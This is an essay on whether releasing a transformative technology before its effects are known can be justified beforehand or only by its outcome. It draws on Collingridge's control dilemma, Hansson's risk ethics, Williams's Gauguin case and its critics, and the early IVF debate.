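# Justifying the Deployment of a Transformative Technology Before Its Effects Are Known

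## What has to be justified, when, and to whom

A transformative technology is one whose spread changes how a society lives or works, not just how people do one task. Electricity and the car are examples. Developers usually have to decide whether to release such a technology before anyone knows what it will do, because most of its effects depend on how millions of other people adopt it. Philosophers of risk, scholars of technology policy and lawyers have asked what reasons a developer can give at that point, and whether a good result can make up for not having had them.

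The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) points out that when Apple launched the iPhone, nobody knew what effects near-universal smartphone use would have. If Steve Jobs had been launching a revolutionary cancer drug instead, society would have insisted on a decade of animal and human trials first.

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks easily from that experience. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn as a pair of spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. Van de Poel admits that the line is blurry. More than fifty years of running reactors have made nuclear power fairly well understood in some respects, but that is a short time compared with the up to 10,000 years for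 which its waste needs safe storage. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook chapter, treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge is slightly experimental.

A technology can be experimental without ever transforming anything, as Google Glass was, and mains electricity is still transformative though it stopped being experimental long ago. The difficult decisions concern technologies that are experimental now and may turn out to be transformative. Van de Poel considers releasing one a social experiment, whatever its developer calls it. Simulations and laboratory tests beforehand remove some of the unknowns, but others can be resolved only once people use the technology.

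### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much a developer can say beforehand depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, like a gambler betting on a fair die. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, a factory owner may have preliminary evidence that a solvent causes cancer but no reliable estimate of how often it would. Under ignorance, the decision-maker does not know some of the possible outcomes. Before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust was producing the smog of Los Angeles, a car maker could not have assigned a probability to exhaust smog because nobody had identified the mechanism.

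Usage varies, and some decision theorists say "ignorance" when only the probabilities are wholly unknown. More importantly, risk in the strict sense is rare. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks the only clear cases are idealised ones, with dice and coins that everybody knows to be fair. In other cases, people who describe a decision as "under risk" have chosen to simplify it. An expert's exact figure does not change this, because experts make mistakes, and for an outsider the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the larger part of the danger.

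When nobody knows what a technology will do, people can still argue from what it might do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson used nanotechnology as his example in a second article, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004). Critics said that nobody should develop it because it could lead to devices for mind control, while enthusiasts said that it had to be developed because it could lead to devices that clear arteries. Nobody knew whether either device was feasible. Hansson calls these mere possibility arguments, but he does not dismiss them. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head for fun, "it might be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop him. However, anyone can invent an unlimited number of such arguments, for or against almost any action.

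Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first is whether the same technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. The second is whether the predicted effect is just as plausible without the technology. The fear of a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who lack it does badly on the second test, because any useful new technology might open a similar gap. The hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap also does badly, because without an outline of how nanotechnology would do this, biotechnology might be just as likely to do it. Developers tend to notice the weakness of the fears more readily than that of the hopes, though both have the same logical form.

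### The control dilemma

It is hard to manage a technology with unknown effects by releasing it, watching, and intervening when something goes wrong. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, and the problem is called the control dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

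Entrenchment makes a technology hard to change. Firms build plants around it, customers rearrange their lives, and both acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge described one mechanism, the "hedging circle", that makes it especially hard to judge a decision by its results. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The planners' forecast then looks correct, although the building programme helped to make it so.

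Collingridge put his trust in decisions that are easy to correct. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and he criticised what he called the "justificationist school" of decision-making. In his view, a developer or a government should prefer options with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. They should keep several technical options open and favour many small units over a few large ones, although small and flexible systems give up economies of scale. This approach also changes what a developer has to show in advance. People can check on the day of a release whether the developer can undo it quickly and cheaply, even when they cannot yet check a claim about its effects in twenty years.

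Historically, technology has been controlled more successfully than the dilemma, taken literally, would allow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. An engineer can estimate a new product's emissions and energy demand before it is used, because the chemistry is familiar. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power are less well understood, but a small number of competent operators can build redundant safeguards into everything they do. The dilemma is most severe where the mechanism of harm is new, as with smog, or where the harm depends on how people behave, as with the effects of smartphones on driving and on adolescents. Transformative technologies tend to present these harder cases, since changes in behaviour are much of what makes them transformative.

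Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. According to the same article, that pattern counts as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

### Learning while the technology is in use

A more direct objection is that people can learn a technology's effects while they can still control it. *Liminal Innovation Practices* (Mertens, 2018) studies clinical settings where experiment overlaps with implementation, and research with care. The innovations are "liminal", or on the threshold, because they are in use while still being developed. Clinicians keep assessing and reshaping them long after introducing them. Mertens concludes that in such cases attention should shift from anticipating the unknown back to observing what is known and predictable.

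Software seems to fit this description even better. A company that runs a search engine on its own servers can change it for every user at once. It can also try a feature on a small share of users first, compare the results, and withdraw it if it does badly. Collingridge's dilemma more or less disappears for faults that such a trial reveals.

The objection is a good one, but it applies to fewer harms than its software examples suggest. A developer can learn about a harm and steer away from it only if the harm meets three conditions. It must appear early to someone who is measuring it, and a company that monitors only clicks and sales will miss harms that don't affect them. It must still be small when it appears. And it must stop or reverse when the developer changes course. The maker of a pesticide that builds up in animal fat can halt production the day the evidence comes in, but the pesticide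 already released will stay where it is. A phone company can update every handset overnight without changing the habits people have formed around them. Irreversible harm is the clearest case where this approach fails, because even when monitoring detects the harm, the information doesn't help those already affected.

Continued development gives a developer a reason to release early, sometimes a strong one. But that reason still depends on a forecast that whatever goes wrong will be gradual, visible and reversible.

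### Four questions about one decision

People who argue about whether a release was "justified" are often answering different questions. Hansson gives an example that helps to separate them. An engineer has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of falling. She does not reinforce it, and it holds.

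According to actualism, the value of an uncertain option is the value of the outcome that actually occurs, which would make the decision right. Hansson thinks this is an unhelpful way to use the word "right", because nobody could then know, when acting, what the right action was, and most of what people want from ethics is guidance on how to act.

The decision to cross was surely unreasonable on the evidence, unless reinforcement was impossibly expensive. Even odds of a collapse made crossing a bad bet beforehand, and the safe crossing did not improve those odds.

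Whether the engineer is to blame usually depends on how reasonable she was, but not always. Suppose a supplier forged the certificates for the steel, a careful engineer used them to calculate that the bridge was safe, and it fell. She decided reasonably, and few people would blame her. Now suppose the file on the bridge shows that it is sound, but a careless engineer sends the transport across without opening the file. She deserves blame even though the evidence supported the crossing, because she would have done the same with a rotten bridge. For developers, the useful standard is foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a competent and careful developer could have anticipated with the knowledge of the time, whether or not this one did. Genus and Stirling also describe accountability for the motives that drive an innovation in the present. A developer may have to answer for the general direction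 of the work even if nobody could have foreseen its particular effects.

If people live under the bridge, the total benefit of the crossing might exceed the expected damage and still give them no reason to accept it, since the benefit goes to others. Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. In his view, a larger total benefit is not enough to override that right, but requiring that each exposed person benefit from each separate risk would be too much to ask, as it would put an end to car traffic. He proposes that the exposure must be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

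Medicine relies on individual consent to justify experiments on people, but consent is hard to apply to the deployment of a technology. Van de Poel argues that a developer often cannot identify everyone the technology will affect, that requiring consent would give each of them a veto, and that the information a rational person would want before consenting may not exist yet. His sixteen conditions for an acceptable experiment instead include approval by democratically legitimate bodies.

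Prospective and retrospective justifications differ in which of these questions they can answer, and when. A prospective justification consists of reasons that a developer can state, and other people can check, when the developer makes the decision. It answers the question about reasonableness. It must also answer the question about acceptance, because there is little sense in seeking agreement to a danger that has already passed. Blame is a mixed case because people assign it afterwards but base it on what the developer knew or could have known before. A decision gains a retrospective justification, if it gains one at all, only from how things turn out or from values that people acquire later. The clearest example is rightness in the actualist's sense.

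Philosophers disagree about whether outcomes can justify anything in a fuller sense than that. Bernard Williams argued that some choices can be justified only by their success. Retrospective endorsement is a weaker notion than justification. It means approving of a past decision, whether or not it was right when made. The engineer's employer may be delighted that she saved the cost of reinforcement without thinking that she decided well.

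### An invented example: release, wait or pilot

Much of what a developer can say in advance concerns timing, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. A technology yields 10 units of benefit a year over the next ten years and then becomes obsolete. Deploying it at full scale has a 20% chance of causing 300 units of harm. The developer has four options.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
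|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 − (0.2 × 300) | 40 |
| Wait a year for a test that settles whether the technology is harmful | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 − (0.2 × 300) | 30 |
| Run a one-year pilot, at a tenth of the scale, that settles the question | 1 − (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 90) | 67 |

The developer drops the technology if the test or pilot gives a bad result, so only 80% of the remaining 90 units count in those rows.

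Deploying now has a positive expected value of 40, so the developer could truthfully announce that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. That would still be a poor reason to deploy now, because delaying a year to run the test is worth 72. A year's delay without any learning would lower the value to 30, so the whole difference between 30 and 72 comes from what the test reveals. Someone who calls for a delay should therefore explain what people will learn during it.

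Even a slow or imperfect test can be worth waiting for. With these numbers, it would be worth waiting up to five years for the test. A one-year test that never raised a false alarm would be better than immediate deployment even if it detected a real harm only a quarter of the time. Estimates like the 20% chance of harm are seldom reliable, but the developer does not have to trust that figure, because the perfect one-year test is the better choice whenever the chance is above about 5%. This reasoning does not extend to harms that nobody has thought of, since a test covers only what it was designed to detect.

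The same arithmetic applies to the liminal objection. Suppose the harm comes gradually, at 30 units a year, and the developer notices it and withdraws the technology after one year. Deploying now is then worth 76, slightly more than waiting for the test. If withdrawal takes two years, both options are worth 72, and if it takes longer, waiting is better. Entrenchment makes withdrawal take longer. If the harm arrives all at once, monitoring doesn't help, and deploying now is again worth 40.

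Pilots have a similar weak point. The figure of 67 is right only if a tenth of the scale does a tenth of the harm. For an organism that spreads by itself, a small release may do as much damage as a large one. If it does, the pilot is worth 1 − 60 + 72 = 13, less than any of the other options.

Expected values also need care when a decision is made only once. Hansson defends them for cases like seat-belt rules, where the large number of accidents makes the average a good guide to what will happen. A unique release has no such average. Deploying now will produce either a gain of 100 units or a loss of 200, not the expected 40, while testing first will produce either a gain of 90 or nothing. A cautious developer therefore has more reason to test than the gap between the expected values of 40 and 72 suggests.

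The table does not show who gains and who is harmed. The pilot's expected harm of 6 units falls on its participants, while nearly all of the benefit it makes possible goes to other people. Under Hansson's principle, the developer must justify the pilot to the participants with something other than the total of 67, such as extra protection or a fair share of what everyone else will gain because they went first.

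## Gauguin: a choice that only success could justify

The best-known argument that an outcome can justify a decision is about a painter. It comes from "Moral Luck", which the British philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1976 and revised in 1981. The website Information Philosopher reproduces the revised text. Williams was attacking an idea he associated with Immanuel Kant, that moral worth depends on what a person wills and never on how things turn out. Talent, health and upbringing come to people unequally, so Williams understood why it is comforting to think that the most important kind of value is equally open to everyone, but he thought the comfort was false. In most of the essay, though, he considers rational justification in general, and asks whether someone can look back on a choice and think himself justified in having made it.

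### The painter and the three rules

Williams calls his painter Gauguin but doesn't claim to follow the real one's life. This Gauguin leaves his family, who have pressing claims on him, for a life in which he believes he can really be a painter. Williams stipulates that Gauguin knows the consequences for them may be grim and is troubled by this.

Neither Gauguin nor anyone else can foresee whether he will succeed. Some projects will fairly predictably work once an obstacle is removed, but Gauguin is betting on a talent he has not yet clearly shown. Williams claims that only success will justify the choice in this situation. On his view, success would give Gauguin a basis for thinking that he was justified, but if he fails, he did the wrong thing and has no such basis.

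Williams considers three rules that a moral theorist might write to justify Gauguin's choice before he leaves. The first would permit a person to neglect other people's claims if he is a great creative artist. Whatever the rule's merits, Gauguin cannot use it, because he does not yet know whether he is a great artist. The second would permit the neglect if he is convinced that he is a great artist. Gauguin could apply that rule before leaving, but so could any stubborn or deluded man, and his delusion would then help justify him. The third would require him to be reasonably convinced, which Williams thinks is, if anything, worse. He asks what reasonable conviction could be in such a case, and whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

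He thinks utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they produce, does not help either. A utilitarian can say afterwards that it was better that Gauguin went, but that is a judgment about what happened, and we learn little from it about Gauguin's decision.

Williams concludes that the justification, if there is one, will be "essentially retrospective". People usually expect to be able to apply a justification while they are choosing, but Gauguin can't. Some people would say that a confident man knew all along, but only after he turned out to be right. That description could not have helped Gauguin tell, on the day he left, whether he was deluded.

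### Why success would make a difference to him

Williams needs to show that success could justify Gauguin's choice, and not only make him happier about it. He starts with ordinary decisions, where he agrees that good reasoning matters more than the result. Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock carefully, but a freak storm keeps the customers away. She is sorry about the loss but stands by her reasoning, and she shows this by ordering the same way next time. Williams points out that she can take this attitude only because she has a policy for a continuing series of similar cases.

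Gauguin's choice differs from a bet in such a series because he stakes his life on a project that will, if it works, give that life much of its significance. If he becomes a painter, he will judge the choice from within a life that rests on it, so it cannot be among his deepest regrets. If he fails, the project will have turned out to be empty, and he will have nothing to set against the harm to his family. In this sense, for Williams, success can justify the decision "for him". However large and risky a bet is, it can be justified in this way only if its outcome shapes the standpoint from which the person later judges it.

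Williams rejected the political philosopher John Rawls's advice to act so that one never needs to blame oneself, however things turn out, because the later self who would do the blaming is partly a product of the choice. Gauguin the painter and Gauguin the family man would judge the choice by different standards, and Williams saw no neutral standard by which to compare the two lives.

### Bad luck and being wrong

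Suppose that Gauguin injures himself on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing, and he has no justification. But the accident doesn't show that he was wrong to go, because he never learns whether he had the gift to be a painter. Williams calls this kind of luck extrinsic because it comes from outside the project. Luck is intrinsic when it concerns what the project itself depends on, which for Gauguin is mainly his gift. He needs both kinds of luck to be justified, but only bad intrinsic luck would show that he was wrong to go.

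Intrinsic luck can lie outside the person who chooses. Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and loses her son to live with Count Vronsky. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without being a mistake. In the novel, the relationship itself fails under the demands placed on it. This is an intrinsic failure, though its causes lie in Vronsky and in society as well as in her. Williams thought cases like Anna's, where the project depends partly on other people, were more typical than Gauguin's.

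### What success does not give him

Even if Gauguin succeeded, his success would not oblige his family to accept his justification. Williams makes this point early in the essay and returns to it at the end with the example of a politician who does something valuable by cheating or injuring people. Everyone else may have good reason to approve, but the people he harmed still have a justified complaint. Williams thought it patronising to tell them that they are too close to the matter to see the whole picture. They can decide for themselves whether to adopt the point of view from which the justification counts.

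Williams also argues, in a passage critics quote less often, that success cannot justify every gamble. A trustee for infants may not gamble with their money, even if they would receive all the winnings, although he would be free to take the same risk with his own. Williams says that if the gamble pays off, the success does not even begin to remove the objection.

### The standard reply

Most philosophers who reject the argument say that luck changes what we know about a decision, not how good the decision was. According to their reply, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, whether Gauguin chose rationally depends on what he had reason to believe about his family's fate, his own talent, and whether a South Sea island would help him to paint. If he had never held a brush and simply felt greatness within him, his reliance on luck would count heavily against him,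 whatever he went on to paint. On some theories, justification depends on more than what the person knew, but even then it depends on the likely outcome rather than the actual one. Williams's critics suspect that he confused being justified in a choice with justifying it afterwards.

On this reply, an outcome can still be evidence of how good the odds were. If all we know about Gauguin is that he became a great painter, we can guess that he showed signs of talent when he left. We learn nothing more about the odds from a safe crossing of Hansson's bridge, because we already know them.

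Williams answered with what he called agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels, including a wish to make amends. Williams thought it would be insane to define rationality so as to rule this out, and he inferred that people cannot assess what they have done purely by how well they chose. The encyclopedia replies that a real driver can hardly ever be certain that he did everything he could. He might have driven a little slower or had his brakes checked more recently, so his regret makes sense on the standard view too. That seems right about most drivers but perhaps not all, since some would want to make amends even after an inquiry had cleared them completely. Even so, a driver can want to make amends without thinking he was wrong to set out that morning, so agent-regret could be entirely rational and the standard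 view of justification still correct.

In *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* (1995), Brian Rosebury defends a demanding version of the view that people should be judged by the evidence available at the time. He holds that people are morally obliged to look for relevant knowledge, and that this obligation becomes stricter as the stakes rise. A person who lacks an important fact must find it or, if nobody can, weigh what its absence means for the plan. Past a certain point, failing to foresee an outcome is no defence. The obligation ends when acting now is likely to do more good than inquiring further.

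The standard reply succeeds against Williams if he is describing the quality of the decision. It is weaker if he is describing what Gauguin can honestly think of his own life, which is how he introduces the subject. In that case, however, the justification is of little use to anyone else, because people deciding whether to let Gauguin go, or whether to follow his example, need a reason when they make the decision.

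### Where Lang thinks the argument stops short

Even if we grant Williams his subject, it is not obvious what about success is supposed to justify the choice. Gerald Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, examines six readings of Williams's essay and finds difficulties in all of them.

The simplest reading is that the paintings are worth the harm. But then it should not matter whether an injury or a lack of talent prevented them, and Williams insists that it does. This reading also would not cover Anna Karenina, whose happiness would have given the world no works of art. Another possibility is that Gauguin is justified by fulfilling himself. Lang replies with "Gauguin 2", who wants only to spend his days painting and does not mind painting badly. He can be sure of fulfilment before he leaves, so his justification does not depend on luck or hindsight.

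Other readings rely on the claim that a successful Gauguin will not regret his choice. Lang doubts that Gauguin could know this in advance, since he might succeed and still regret it. The lorry driver did nothing wrong and still feels terrible, so it is unclear why a successful Gauguin should feel any better. And if Gauguin has no regrets, he may just have stopped caring about his family, which would be a fact about him rather than about the limits of morality.

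Lang's preferred reading is that success transforms Gauguin's outlook, so that he comes to endorse both his aim and what he did to reach it. This reading fits the text best, but it raises the problem of "Gauguin 3", who paints for years, produces very little of value, and is bitterly disappointed. He then comes to feel that the attempt was what mattered all along, and his regrets fade. If a change of outlook is enough, he is as justified as the successful painter, and achievement no longer matters. Some changes of outlook are also for the worse, and Lang complains that Williams gives no way to tell which ones to respect. A defender of ordinary morality can therefore say that Gauguin simply abandoned morality rather than escaping it by good luck.

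### Later values and later information

Bernhard Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, keeps part of Williams's idea by separating two changes that can follow a decision. The person learns how things turned out, and may also come to care about different things. In unrestricted retrospective evaluation, people judge the old decision using their current values and all the information they now have. In restricted retrospective evaluation, they use their current values but only the information available at the time of the decision.

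To show the difference, Salow compares his own Gauguin with two variants. In Salow's main case, painting is only a hobby when Gauguin leaves his family, and he then discovers that he has a great talent. Gauguin the Gambler takes the family savings to Las Vegas, puts everything on a single number at roulette, and wins. He feels sick about the risk but is glad he took it. Gauguin the Ill-Fated goes to Tahiti, discovers that he is extremely talented, and comes to love the world of art, but then a rare disease stops him painting. He now thinks art is worth such sacrifices, but since he was never going to succeed, he wishes he had stayed at home.

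| Case | Later values, information of the time (restricted) | Later values and later information (unrestricted) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauguin, who succeeds | Approves | Approves |
| The Gambler, who wins | Disapproves | Approves |
| The Ill-Fated, who falls ill | Approves | Disapproves |

Salow thinks that only the restricted kind protects anyone from blame, and the Gambler is his best evidence. On a wheel with 38 pockets, 38 fathers could each bet the family savings on a different number. One would certainly get rich, but he would have reasoned no better than the other 37, so it would be odd to blame only them.

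Restricted evaluation can differ from the original judgement only if the person's values have changed, and Salow requires the new values to have a genuine claim on the person. Otherwise, anyone could come to approve of a past choice by becoming perverse enough. He thinks such changes mainly involve the special concern that people properly have for their own relationships and projects. In his clearest example, a couple can adopt either Alfred or Bob. Without them, Alfred will have a tolerable life and Bob will almost certainly have a miserable one. They choose Alfred because he has a cute smile, although they know enough to see that this is wrong. Years later Alfred is their son, and his welfare rightly matters to them more than a stranger's. Using only what they knew then, but with the love they have now, they approve of the choice.

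Salow agrees with Elizabeth Harman and R. Jay Wallace, who had already argued that being glad of a past act does not affect whether it was right. But he claims that the couple should not feel remorse, and he supports this with an analogy. Omar has a boat and can save either three children on one island or one child, your daughter, on another. He wrongly goes to your daughter. You can admit that he acted wrongly and that the parents of the other three may blame him, but you are poorly placed to blame him yourself, because you would have wanted him to do this given what he knew. Salow thinks the couple are in roughly the same position towards their younger selves as you are towards Omar.

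Salow more tentatively extends this to blame by others. Blame seems to call for remorse, so if remorse would be out of place, blame would be too. The hard case is Bob, who grew up in the bad orphanage. Salow considers making an exception for victims, as Williams did, but leans towards saying that Bob may be upset, and perhaps even demand compensation, without being right to blame. Many readers will find that hard to accept. Salow calls the territory murky, and he doubts that art outweighs family duty for Gauguin.

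### From the painter to the developer

In *Moral luck and computer ethics*, David Horner (2010) applied the Gauguin case to computing because he thought writers on the ethics of technology had unjustly neglected luck. Computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can program the same machine to do almost anything. Horner argues that this leads to ever more complex, unreliable and uncertain systems, and that chance plays a larger part as people use them in more settings. This makes it harder to say what a professional is responsible for. For example, two programmers might make the same careless mistake in the same kind of scheduling routine, but one routine ends up in a recipe website and the other in a hospital, where patients miss their treatment.

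The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls this resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out. It also describes a response in which the second programmer is responsible for more but is not more blameworthy. An earlier version of Horner's argument, in *Moral luck and Computer Ethics* (2009), also covers luck in the problems and decisions that people face. For instance, a developer with no close rival may never have to choose between finishing the tests and releasing first. Horner thinks that how to resolve such cases depends on the moral theory one starts from, and a follow-up paper, *Moral luck information ethics and natural goodness*, finds none of the standard theories particularly robust against luck. This is a good case that luck affects what developers have to answer for, but it does not follow that success can justify them, and Gauguin's situation differs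 from theirs in important ways.

A company that deploys a transformative technology puts different people at risk than Gauguin does. He harms a few people he knows and stakes his own life on the result. A company may harm millions of people who never bought its product, while its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The company is therefore closer to Williams's trustee than to his painter. Unlike a trustee, it was never appointed to look after those people's interests. But if success does not excuse a trustee for gambling with money he had permission to handle, it is hard to see why it should excuse a company that never had permission. The company's best answer is that a useful technology benefits the public, as the politician's act did. Even then, on Williams's account, the people it harmed have a complaint.

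Another difference is that Gauguin's success depends largely on him, whereas a transformative technology succeeds or fails through what millions of other people do with it. Its developer is therefore more like Anna Karenina. Suppose a company builds a social network to make people less lonely. If a war destroys its data centres, that is extrinsic bad luck. If the network runs perfectly and its users become lonelier, the project itself has failed, even though the engineers did everything they set out to do. The company can avoid this verdict by deciding afterwards that its aim was only to connect people, much as Gauguin 3 decided that the attempt was what mattered. An outsider can hold the company to the verdict only if it said at the start what would count as failure.

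Salow's distinction gives developers a weaker defense than it first seems to. A company that ignored warnings and happened to succeed is in the Gambler's position, and restricted evaluation leaves out its good results because they became known only later. It often leaves out users' gratitude for the same reason. A couple who met through a dating site have good reason to be glad it exists, but its founders knew nothing at launch that connected the site with those two people. The parents, by contrast, knew from the start that adoption was good for Alfred.

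A broader change in values could do more, by leading people to approve of a launch even when they consider only what its makers knew. People who come to prize being reachable at every hour, for example, may approve of the launch of the mobile phone in this way. But the phone helped to form that preference, just as painting formed the standards of the later Gauguin. Lang's complaint applies here, because the change in values could be an improvement or a deterioration. People's present approval does not settle which it is, so someone would have to argue for the new values on other grounds.

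A developer can often test first, which is perhaps the most important difference from Gauguin. Williams presents Gauguin's choice as all or nothing, and his joke about the professors of art works because no expert could have told Gauguin whether he would become a great painter. But a developer can sensibly ask toxicologists whether a solvent causes cancer, or run a pilot in one town before selling a product in every town. A company that makes many releases also faces a continuing series of similar decisions, and Williams himself says that in such a series the quality of the reasoning matters more than any single result.

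A pilot in one town can't show what happens to friendship or work once nearly everyone has the product, and there is no expert on those effects to consult. A developer may be as ignorant about them as Gauguin was about his gift. Rosebury's standard still applies to that ignorance. A developer meets it by looking for what can be known and allowing for what cannot, for instance by keeping the release easy to reverse. But a developer who skipped a one-year trial that would have settled the question cannot claim, as Gauguin could, that there was no way to find out.

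## The first IVF birth and the first gene-edited babies

There may be no ethical way to test whether some technologies cause harm. In the early 1970s, two American critics made this argument about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in her womb. They said the only way to find out whether IVF damages children is to make a child and see, and that nobody is entitled to do that to a child. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe went ahead despite this objection, and Louise Brown, the first person conceived through IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. Millions more IVF births have followed. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, he reminded the public of the panic over Brown's birth.

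### What Edwards and Steptoe knew

Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, and Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, began working together in 1968. Steptoe could collect eggs through a small incision with a laparoscope, a thin viewing tube. Johnson's *Robert Edwards* (2011) recounts how Barry Bavister, a Cambridge student, made the fluid in the dish more alkaline, which helped solve a problem that had held Edwards up for years. In their 1969 paper, 18 of 56 human eggs showed signs of fertilisation, but only two had the pair of nuclei expected in a normal fertilisation. Within two years the team had grown embryos to the blastocyst stage, when an embryo is ready to implant in the womb. *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, a tribute, recalls that an eminent Cambridge professor still dismissed the work in 1974, saying that the embryos in Edwards's photographs were all dead.

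These results suggested that the method might produce a pregnancy. Evidence about the health of a child had to come from animals, and there was little of it. The physician Leon Kass, one of the two critics, reviewed it in 1971. In a recent mouse experiment, nearly half of the transferred embryos had become full-term, apparently normal young. Researchers had reported no gross deformities in mice or rabbits, but they had not looked systematically for subtler defects or for defects that appear later in life. Benjamin Brackett, an American researcher, counted fewer than 200 rabbits, about as many mice and fewer than 50 rats born after IVF. His count appears in a collection of papers for a US government panel, published as the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Researchers had failed with livestock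 and monkeys, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*.

Edwards thought this was enough. He argued that early embryos were highly resistant to malformation in the species studied. He also pointed out that nobody had required primate studies for kidney transplants or the contraceptive pill, and that many infertile couples would lose their chance of a child while waiting for them. Edwards (2001) recalled that he and Steptoe had agreed to stop if any danger to patients or children emerged.

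In 1971 Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe asked the UK Medical Research Council (MRC) for long-term funding, and the MRC refused. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (Johnson, Franklin and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed the decision from the archives. The referees and the board feared fatal abnormalities and wanted primate experiments first. They set a high bar for safety because they regarded the work as purely experimental, not as a possible treatment. They also doubted the clinical arrangements in Cambridge, disliked the applicants' high media profile, and gave infertility a low priority compared with population control. Edwards thought it unjust to cite overpopulation against what he called "such an underprivileged minority".

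Johnson and colleagues relate that the MRC rapidly became an enthusiastic supporter of IVF after the birth of just two healthy babies. The births answered one of the MRC's doubts by showing that IVF could be a treatment, but they were very weak evidence about safety. If IVF had damaged half of all children conceived through it, there would still have been a one in four chance that the first two were both healthy. Doctors would have needed about 300 healthy births in a row to be 95% confident that the risk of serious damage was below 1%.

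Those two births followed 457 treatment cycles in 282 couples, of whom 112 reached embryo transfer, according to *The Evolving Concept of Poor-Prognosis for Women Undertaking IVF*. Kass worried that researchers could easily exploit the hopes of childless couples. He cited Sylvia Allen, a 34-year-old woman who told a reporter in 1970 that she hoped to receive an embryo within weeks. The doctors never implanted one. Edwards replied that his patients knew the methods might fail and that other women might benefit instead. A later history, *IVF: The women who helped make it happen*, supports his account on the surviving evidence, and the women could refuse treatment whether or not he was right.

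### The argument that nobody may run the test

Kass argued against IVF in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He wanted normal young from monkeys as a minimum, but he thought only human children could provide a complete test. A human embryo might react differently to handling or to a chemical in the culture fluid, and tests on monkeys could not show whether a child would grow up with an intellectual disability. Examining the human embryo would not be enough either, because a microscope reveals only gross faults, most genetic tests of the time would have damaged the embryo, and the transfer itself might do harm after the last inspection.

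Parents may accept a risk for a sick child because the treatment might help that child. But the child whom IVF might damage had no illness to treat and did not yet exist. Kass wrote that "one cannot ethically choose for him the unknown hazards that he must face" and at the same time choose to give him the life in which to face them. Unlike the first volunteers in a drug trial, the first IVF child could not decide whether to accept unknown hazards.

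Kass called for a moratorium, at least until researchers could assess and assure the procedure's safety. This conflicts with his claim that only use in humans can fully test the procedure, because then the moratorium could never end. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, surveying the debate for the Ethics Advisory Board, found several arguments mixed together. Some critics thought that researchers had not done enough laboratory work, and more animal experiments could have changed their minds. Others thought that no amount of laboratory work could reveal a risk like intellectual disability, so nobody should ever begin. A third argument, a moral one, was that early attempts would predictably produce some damaged children, and doctors may not relieve infertility by that means. Kass made all of these arguments at one point or another.

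The other critic, the Princeton theologian Paul Ramsey, was more consistent. In *On In Vitro Fertilization*, his testimony to the same board, he said that nobody could ever remove the possibility of a damaged child, and that the United States should therefore never allow IVF. He also had objections about abortion, marriage and the design of descendants. He testified after Louise Brown's birth, but one healthy child did not change his mind because he had never claimed that every IVF child would be damaged.

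Joseph Fletcher, another ethicist, objected that no researcher can guarantee the absence of harm, and that a rule requiring such a guarantee would stop all research on humans. Fletcher and some others would have accepted IVF if it were no riskier than ordinary conception. Kass came close to agreeing, since he asked only that IVF cause no more defects than would occur without it. But he thought doctors should not start until they knew it met that standard.

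A child damaged by IVF could not have had a healthier life, because without IVF the child would not have existed. This weakens Kass's comparison of IVF to giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe limb defects, because a child harmed by thalidomide would have been born anyway, without the defects. For a similar reason, American judges had rejected "wrongful life" suits, in which people sued over the circumstances of their own birth. Ramsey thought the judges were right in general but wanted state legislatures to make an exception for IVF, because its doctors knowingly took the risk before the child's life began.

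Kass made a better comparison, to a doctor who inseminates a woman with sperm he has deliberately irradiated. The resulting child might also owe its existence to the procedure, and the doctor would still have acted very badly. So it can be wrong to create a child carelessly even if the child has a life worth living and could not have had a better one. But this supports a duty of care rather than a ban. Banning every unknown risk to an unconceived child would also have ruled out the first use of frozen sperm, and perhaps any pregnancy in a woman taking a new medicine.

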